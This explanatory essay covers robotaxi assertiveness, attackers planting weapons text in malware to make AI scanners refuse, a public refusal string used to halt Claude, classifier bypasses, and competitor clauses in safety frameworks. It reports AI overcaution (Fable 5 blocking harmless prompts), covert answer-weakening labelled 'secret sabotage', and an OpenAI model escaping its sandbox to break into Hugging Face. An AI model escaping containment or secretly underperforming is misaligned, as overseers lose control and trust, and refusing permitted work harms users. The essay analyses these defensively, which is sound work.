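In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the human drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward. Most of them were probably just driving as usual. People were more clearly hostile in Chandler, Arizona, where police recorded 21 incidents of harassment of Waymo's test vans in the two years to late 2018. Some threw rocks or slashed tyres, which is sabotage, but one driver repeatedly tried to force the vans off the road.

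In July 2023 activists in San Francisco began disabling empty robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The software treated the cone as an obstacle, so the car stood still until somebody removed it. The group, Safe Street Rebel, was protesting before state regulators voted on whether to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand. Among other things, it complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The city's transport and fire chiefs had made the same complaint, and according to Fortune (2025), they flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis coming to a standstill in traffic. The activists were thus exploiting the same tendency to stop that they were protesting against. The regulators approved the expansion in August.

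Worse, people can trap a passenger by standing in front of the car. In 2024 two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo this way and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car stayed stopped. A human driver might have reversed or crept forward until they stepped aside. Other passengers have described similar harassment, but nobody has published a rate per million trips, so it is unclear how common these incidents are or whether they are increasing.

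### Waymo's move to assertive driving

Google wanted its self-driving cars to be less timid long before it had robotaxis that people could bully. In 2015 the head of the project, Chris Urmson, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars braked unexpectedly. Google responded by making the cars creep forward at stop signs and pause less often.

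Ten years later, people in San Francisco noticed a larger change. SFist (2025) reported in June that Waymos had started to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side, which many human drivers do although it is technically illegal. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described cars that changed lanes in a tunnel, failed to signal and went before their turn at a four-way stop. One man said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front.

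Waymo confirmed that it had changed the driving on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a product director, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo had needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars disrupt traffic if they are too passive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The law forbids drivers both to cross a double yellow line and to obstruct traffic, so Waymos now cross the line to get past, as a person would. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, said that his team had expected a trade-off between obeying the law and journey times. Instead, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, they found that assertive cars were more predictable.

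Some of the new behaviour was illegal. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. They could not issue a ticket because California law at the time did not allow them to cite a car without a driver. A Waymo also killed a well-known neighbourhood cat that autumn, though no evidence links the death to the change in driving.

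### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

The most serious complaints concern school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports of Waymos driving past stopped buses, sometimes after slowing or stopping first. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software, and said it had already finished installing the fix by mid-November.

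The correction seems not to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed the correction. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The company says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

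If a car stops for a bus and then drives on too soon, the cause could be assertive driving, or the car could equally have misread the bus's signals. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published evidence that would show which explanation is right.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked car and its vehicle braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. If so, the car was braking to give way when it hit the child, though investigators may still ask whether it should have been going more slowly near a school.

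### Crash rates

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. According to Waymo, over 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

The company chose this method, but independent research broadly agrees with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In San Francisco, the second reduction was only 35 per cent. All of this driving came before the changes people noticed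 in 2025, so the figures don't measure the effect of those changes.

An earlier edition of Waymo's figures ends in December 2025, so subtracting its totals from the later edition's gives an estimate for the first half of 2026.

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | about 0.60 |
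| The same, San Francisco only | 0.77 | about 0.48 |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 5 | 2 |

In San Francisco, the injury rate fell by more than a third while Waymo was driving assertively. The totals for 2026 include up to 8.6 million miles in Atlanta that the earlier edition left out, but that doesn't affect the San Francisco figures. Because the software also improved in other ways during that time, the figures don't show that assertive driving made the cars safer, though they make it unlikely that assertiveness made them much more dangerous.

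Harm from excess caution would show up most clearly in front-to-rear crashes. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the IIHS data, Waymos hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit Waymos from behind only 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars. Unexpected braking may explain part of that gap, but even a perfect driver can do little about an inattentive driver behind. Still, caution did not make Waymos more likely than other cars to be hit from behind.

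### Correction or erosion

Waymo's changes affect people differently. A car that drives around a parked truck gives up little protection and stops blocking the street. A car that rolls forward before a pedestrian has finished crossing narrows the safeguard, because it reduces the safety margin for someone the law protects. Driving past a stopped school bus is worse, and exploitation can't explain it, because nobody gains by making a Waymo wait for children.

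Waymo's stated reasons for making its cars more assertive were busy streets and disrupted traffic, and neither manager mentioned bullying. The comparison to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him was Bindley's own. Caution also causes trouble when nobody exploits it. When a power cut put traffic lights out in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked the roads. This and Google's similar changes in 2015 suggest that Waymo would have made its cars more assertive even if every pedestrian had been polite. Other people's pushiness probably added to the pressure, since passive cars disrupt traffic partly because some drivers never let them in. But Waymo appears to have kept the protection that people exploit most openly, which is that its cars won't drive at someone who stands in the way.

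Crash counts can't show whether pedestrians have lost protection, because two injuries in 100 million miles are too few to reveal a trend. Near misses would be more useful. If Waymo has only corrected excess caution, its cars should brake unnecessarily less often, and drivers should hit them from behind less often, while pedestrians with the right of way get as much time and space as before. If it has weakened the safeguard, those pedestrians should get less time and space. Waymo could measure these changes by comparing cars with the old and new software on the same streets in the same week.

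To find out whether exploitation caused the change, researchers would need to know how often people stepped out or cut in without the right of way before each software update, and whether Waymo made its cars more assertive where this happened most. Engineers' records of the problems they were trying to solve would be better evidence. Waymo's cars film their surroundings, but federal rules require companies to report only crashes, not how many miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage.

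## Attackers who make AI models refuse, and how companies respond

AI companies build their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and an attacker can exploit this by giving a model forbidden material to read so that it stops working. In June 2026 security researchers found malicious software that carried text about weapons, apparently so that an AI model checking the file would refuse to continue. That summer Anthropic tightened and then loosened the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, but not in response to this kind of attack.

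### Trained refusals and classifiers

A company can train the model itself to decline harmful requests, usually with a sentence or two explaining why. It can also run a separate classifier, as Anthropic does with Claude. OpenAI used both methods for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity.

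Software that uses the model receives the two kinds of refusal differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, a model that declines on its own writes an ordinary reply. When a classifier intervenes, it stops the answer, sometimes partway through, and the software receives a code marking a refusal. A classifier can therefore stop a model before it says something useful.

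Text inside a file can cause either kind of refusal. A model receives its user's instructions and the file as one text, and can't reliably distinguish the two. It may treat a line in the file as a request from the user and refuse it. Planting text to steer a model this way is called prompt injection.

A classifier can block the file without making that mistake, because it checks everything the model reads. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that files, search results and stored memories can trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing objectionable. The two-stage check on a related model, Claude Opus 5, covers the same material, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The checks have to be this broad because attackers could easily evade a classifier that ignored files.

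### Weapons text in malware

Programmers build software from packages of free code that they download from public libraries such as npm and PyPI. Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads itself through these packages. Many companies now use an AI model to check packages before installing them. According to Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud campaign evolution* (2026), the campaign's first attempt to mislead AI scanners came in a wave of PyPI packages on 8 June 2026.

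A week later Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, described an npm package that his employer, the security company JFrog, had examined. It contained working library code as cover and a disguised malicious program that ran as soon as anyone installed the package. The malicious file opened with text that looked like classified documents about weapon systems. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of a similar file, in which the text was in a comment. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text did not affect how the malware ran.

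Prompt injection against a scanner usually tries to make the model examine the malware and wrongly report it as "clean". Researchers found a prompt of this kind, which is a form of evasion, in the same campaign. The weapons text instead makes the model refuse, as its developers intended it to do with such material. The refusal is a false alarm by the model's safeguard, and the scanner then misses the malware if its owner has set it up to treat a refusal as "nothing found".

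JFrog gave the file to several AI products in the ways that people normally use them.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through its programming interface (API) | Blocked |
| Gemini, as a chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Read to the end and found the malware |
| DeepSeek | Read to the end and found the malware |
| Qwen, running on a local computer | Read to the end and found the malware |

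The blocked models still recognized the attack. Cohen watched some of the answers being generated and saw the model point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the safety layer erased its unfinished analysis. Gemini's two results also suggest that the outcome depended more on how a company had set up its safeguards than on how capable the model was.

The test covered one file under mid-June settings, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their products. OpenAI puts safeguards on ChatGPT too, so the test does not show that only unrestricted models can read such a file. It also does not show that the trick got any package past a working scanner. JFrog caught this package by signs that can be detected without AI, such as a program that ran on installation even though the package supposedly contained only type definitions. The analysis Schneier quotes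 also describes the trick as practical only against "naive LLM-first triage systems", meaning scanners that rely on a language model for the first check.

In a second case, the security company ESET found a malicious script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used early in an attack on a Ukrainian target. A comment in the script contained a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker. The script was written to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that downloads further malware. ESET did not report whether the target used an AI scanner or whether the comment stopped one, but the group evidently thought it might face one. In other recent attacks, the group had also checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known tools for analysing malware.

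### Why no answer must never count as "safe"

The effect of a refusal depends on how the scanner's owner handles it. Cohen advises sending the file to conventional analysis, to an isolated computer where it can run harmlessly, or to a person. ESET recommends that no single language model be allowed to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik suggests recording the file as "assessment incomplete" and trying again with another method.

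Developers can easily mishandle refusals by accident. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that only checks for errors will miss it. If a company submits files in a batch, a refused request is also marked as succeeded. A carelessly built scanner could therefore log a file as checked when the model never finished reading it.

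A refusal is also evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scans 100,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious. A fifth of the malicious packages contain text planted to make the model refuse, and one in 2,000 harmless packages contains text that happens to have the same effect. The model will refuse about 70 packages, 20 of them malicious, so a refused package is nearly 300 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. One person could examine all 70, and if the company has someone do so, the planted text will expose the malware to review instead of hiding it.

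John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, has predicted that users will demand less restricted models. Defenders already have reasons to want them. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that safeguards on commercial models block legitimate work such as analysing malware, and describes a 2026 security incident in which a company's main AI model refused forensic requests. Scale Labs, which studied how often models refuse network defenders, calls these refusals a "safety-induced denial of service".

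JFrog's test makes the prediction plausible, because a team whose scanner kept refusing files could switch to the local Qwen model the same day. But the team would then be relying on a single model again, which other planted text might fool. Sending refused files to a second check takes little extra work and keeps the safeguard on. It is not known which of these options most companies have chosen.

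### The refusal test string

Attackers did not always need to write about weapons to stop Claude, because Anthropic's guide for developers used to include a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that made the model's safety system refuse. The string let developers check that their software could handle an answer that stopped without explanation. Otherwise, they would have had to write a request that broke Anthropic's rules and hope that a classifier caught it.

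The string was public, so anyone who could get it into material that Claude read could halt the model. Frichette explained in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that one copy could keep the model refusing until somebody deleted it, because chat software normally sends the whole conversation with each new message. An outsider could stop an automated system from reviewing code or sorting support tickets, and a customer could stop an automated compliance check on their own account. Frichette also linked to a report of malware that used the string. He considered the problem a risk in how developers built their products, not a flaw in Claude.

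Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr wrote that he was receiving a lot of AI-generated spam and had added the string to every page of his site. In his tests, Claude's safety filter paused the chat when someone asked about a page. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude out of his code, and Aphyr thought it would.

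According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its systems by May 2026 so that the string no longer worked. The string is no longer in the company's guide, and the change isn't listed in the May entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Misuse is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference because no reason appears in either document.

Even if misuse was the reason, the change strengthened Anthropic's safeguards rather than removing one. The classifiers still blocked harmful requests, and outsiders lost a reliable way to cause false alarms. Honest developers also lost a string they had found useful for testing.

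### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

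Anthropic said it made the classifiers broad on purpose so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Most requests about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones, fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifier blocks even requests that are probably harmless, so anyone who slips slightly past it usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

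Users soon noticed that Anthropic's Fable 5 was refusing harmless prompts. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected complaints about blocked greetings and a security specialist who could not get help with a résumé. An immunologist wrote that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and an average can hide frequent fallbacks for a small group of users. If 3 per cent of sessions were about biology, and all of those but no others fell back, the average would be only 3 per cent, but biologists could not use the model for their work.

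### The hidden limits

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made it give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the reaction from AI researchers, some of whom normally agreed with the company about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

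Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they must be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could cover fewer requests and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic said it had made the wrong choice and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

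The explanation is sound but incomplete. An attacker can learn from a visible refusal which requests trigger the classifier, and can use this to avoid a refusal or cause one. But a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer can't report a false alarm, so Anthropic would have had trouble learning how often its hidden safeguard was wrong. The company also warned that with visible safeguards, users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

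### The export controls and the stronger classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards too.

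Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By its account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the finding, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the test.

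The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, but did not say by how much. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and basic biology questions.

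Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates how severe such bypasses are, so that companies and governments could agree on when to act. Anthropic's draft gives the lowest rating to a technique that adds nothing to what an attacker can already do with other tools. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would probably rate close to zero. A government might want someone other than the affected company to make that comparison.

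### The August update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a change in the other direction, a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. After consulting experts, Anthropic had rewritten its rules for what the classifier should block to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on examples based on them. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

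Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calls such work dual-use because it can serve both medicine and weapons, and said Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic had narrowed the safeguard without removing it, and at least by design it still covered the dangers it existed for.

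The company hardened its safeguards because Amazon researchers had evaded them. This took 18 days, while the model was off the market and the government waited. The company also narrowed its safeguards 59 days after launch, in response to false alarms in biology.

However, the August update is not a case of a company relaxing a safeguard because attackers had exploited it. Nobody had provoked the biology false alarms. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifier that caused them too broad, and had said on the first day that it hoped to narrow it. Complaints may have sped up the work, but Anthropic had already planned it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention malware that provokes refusals.

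Safeguards remained stricter for cybersecurity. On its help page, which now also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for security work. In September 2026 the company resumed charging for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, in the categories where it measured few false alarms: biology, the development of advanced AI, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity was not on the list, which suggests that false alarms were still more common there.

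Anthropic says its charge for refusals is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, because attackers who test thousands of requests will now pay for each one refused. But if an attacker plants text about biological weapons in a file and a company's scanner refuses it, the company pays for that refusal, though the amount for one file would be small.

### Whether misses rose

Anthropic has not published figures that show whether the August update let more dangerous requests through. The company wrote that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gave no rate for the old classifier or the new one. The 85 per cent figure counts all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were justified.

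For every 100 biology requests that the old classifier would have sent to another model, the new one sends about 15. If no more than 15 of the original 100 were harmful or dual-use, the new classifier could in principle still catch all of them. If 30 were, it must now miss at least half. The old classifier blocked almost everything about biology, including everyday health questions, so it is plausible that less than 15 per cent of the requests it blocked were harmful or dual-use. But Anthropic has not published that figure, and even a low one would not prove that the new classifier picks the right requests.

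The cases of misuse in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which date from December 2025 to August 2026, involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is some indirect reassurance about Fable 5, but the report presents only a selection of the misuse Anthropic detected. Fable 5 was also available for less than three of those nine months, and the new biology classifier for less than one.

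Anthropic could compare the old and new classifiers directly by running the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, through both and publishing how many got past each. It could do this without revealing the requests. For earlier classifiers, it has already reported both sides of the trade-off, how often they refused harmless queries and how well they resisted attack.

### Fewer refusals for verified users

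A request to find vulnerabilities in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and a classifier usually can't determine which from the request alone. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber to address this by checking the user as well as the request. Verified defenders get fewer refusals, while the standard safeguards still apply to everyone else.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. Asked to write a demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw, the ordinary model declined and offered safer alternatives, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. The model wrote the demonstration for a verified user, but declined to try it on a live server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, did so. OpenAI had trained that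 version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable. Verified users still could not get help with stealing passwords, spreading malware or breaking into other people's systems.

OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
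| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

After approval, an administrator must still enable the access. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers. Some safeguards apply even to Red users.

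Anthropic similarly lets security professionals whose work runs into refusals apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists apply to a separate programme with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic said in June that approved biology researchers would use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Since 9 November 2026 it has offered Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

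Verification is harder to fake than a statement of permission in a request, which anyone can type or plant in a file. Scale Labs therefore recommends that AI systems treat authorisation as a signal separate from the text. But a cyberdefence programme may not solve the problem that JFrog found, because the text planted in the malware was about weapons. A malware analyst with permission to receive help on hacking may still run into the safeguards on weapons.

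### Verification as a new target

Granting access by identity gives attackers a reason to steal a verified user's login, set up a plausible company, or recruit someone who already has access. A stolen account could be more useful to them than a way past a classifier, because it would work on many kinds of request until somebody noticed.

OpenAI's precautions suggest it takes this risk seriously. In June 2026 it began requiring individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use logins that resist phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages or websites. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from internet addresses that the customer has registered. In November, Anthropic introduced an option to restrict access to listed addresses, to limit the damage from a leaked access key. These measures make a stolen login harder to use but do little to stop an employee from misusing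 real access at the office. Neither company has published figures on how often attackers have obtained verified access.

The hardest applicants to judge may be real scientists with harmful aims. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory can have genuine staff, equipment and publications. Checking such an applicant's identity may not reveal their intentions, so the company still needs to monitor what verified users do.

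Verification also shuts out some people who mean no harm. Individuals can't normally apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher looking for flaws in free software has to use OpenAI's newest models with the standard refusals. A large security firm can spread the work of applying over hundreds of employees, but a student or volunteer has more reason to turn to an unrestricted model, as Scott-Railton predicted.

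## The argument that rivals accept no such limits

Some of those responsible for a safeguard relax it before anyone has exploited it, because they expect a rival to operate without one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this "has not yet arisen". Also in February, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic lift two limits on military use of Claude, partly so that American forces could stay ahead of their competitors.

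The compliance paradox begins with an enemy who fakes protected signs. This argument needs only a rival who might behave badly. It runs as follows:

1. The limit costs us capability.
2. Our rival accepts no such limit.
3. The rival will turn the difference into an advantage.
4. The harm from that advantage will exceed the harm that the limit prevents.
5. So we should remove the limit.

### Testing the premises

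Anyone who keeps a limit can test the first premise by running the same system with and without it. The burden varies widely. Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1 per cent to the computing that Claude needs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent, so a training run of 100 days would take about 120 on the same machines. Sometimes the real obstacle is something other than the limit. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change for holding back AI in the American armed forces, and calls it a fallacy to blame policies or ethical worries.

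The claim that a rival accepts no such limits requires evidence that the rival usually hides. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and politicians demanded that the United States close the gap. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful. AI researchers can test a competitor's public model by sending it dangerous requests, but they can't see how the company guards a model it is still training.

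A rival that accepts no limits may still not benefit. After Germany abandoned prize rules in 1917, its submarines sank as much shipping as planned, but the campaign brought the United States into the war. Similar contests in which the less restrained side gained a lasting advantage would be good evidence for the third premise.

The fourth premise compares a harm that the limit prevents now with a much larger one that may never happen. Let H be the harm the limit prevents and D the harm if the rival gains its advantage. Let p be the chance that the rival really has no such limit, a the chance that it then turns the difference into an advantage, and s the share of the resulting harm that removing our own limit would avert. Removal pays only if

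p × a × s × D > H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 20 and D is 100. Someone who sets p, a and s to 1 will compare 100 with 20 and remove the limit. If p is 0.8, a is 0.5 and s is 0.25, the left side falls to 10 and the limit should stay. People who make the argument often leave out s. A limit that barely reduces capability has a low s, because removing it would hardly slow the rival down.

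Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify removing the limit if the keeper can narrow it or provide the same protection with less burden, as the gallery did when it gave its guard a camera.

### When both sides would rather keep the limit

People who make this argument also treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, although the rival may be making the same argument about them. The table shows invented payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

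| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| We keep the limit | 4 | 0 |
| We drop it | 3 | 2 |

If v is the chance that the rival keeps the limit, keeping ours is worth 4v and dropping it is worth 3v + 2(1 − v), so keeping it is better when v is above two thirds. Each side would therefore keep the limit if it were confident enough that the other would too, and inspections could provide that confidence. But if dropping the limit while the other side kept it were worth 5 instead of 3, each side would do better to drop it whatever the other did. Inspections would then help only if a breach also led to some penalty.

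AI companies usually say they would be careful if their competitors were. But a company with several competitors needs confidence in all of them. If each of five competitors independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a limit, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

### Competitor clauses at the AI companies

Several AI companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies for handling dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included one since April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep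 its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. The last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, but both could still lower their safeguards in response to a third company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4, and if the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The condition about overall risk would apply each time, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival makes the world more dangerous.

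Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to separate measures it will take regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is to protect models against theft by well-resourced state hackers. Such protection at one company prevents less harm if spies can easily steal an equally capable model from another.

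Under the July edition, what Anthropic promises about its most capable models depends on its rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
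| A competitor close behind with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic rewrote the policy for the case in the last row. If the company relies heavily on the risk from other companies to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better measure a competitor has introduced at similar cost.

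The change was smaller in practice than the lost promise suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI policy, points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Since October 2024, a footnote in the older policy had also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. But the company had presented the promise to pause as firm. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

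The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made a similar reservation without OpenAI's list of conditions, warning that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month included the comparison with rivals in its definition of danger, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same, Meta could decide that its own model needs fewer safeguards without invoking a special clause.

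No company is known to have formally used such a clause to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, while Anthropic, Google and Meta could more easily let a competitor's behaviour influence a decision without outsiders noticing. The clearest case of the rival argument changing a policy is Anthropic's rewrite, which removed a promise about future models.

OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as unfinished. Some of the company's duties, however, no longer depend on its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets Californian and European law, which also binds its large competitors in those markets.

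### A company that paused alone

OpenAI provided some evidence about the third premise that summer. During internal tests, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what it could do. Separately, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

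*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. It gave up about two weeks of one kind of training, put its largest run on hold, and required costly new monitoring for its most capable models. It did not wait for competitors to do the same. On 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

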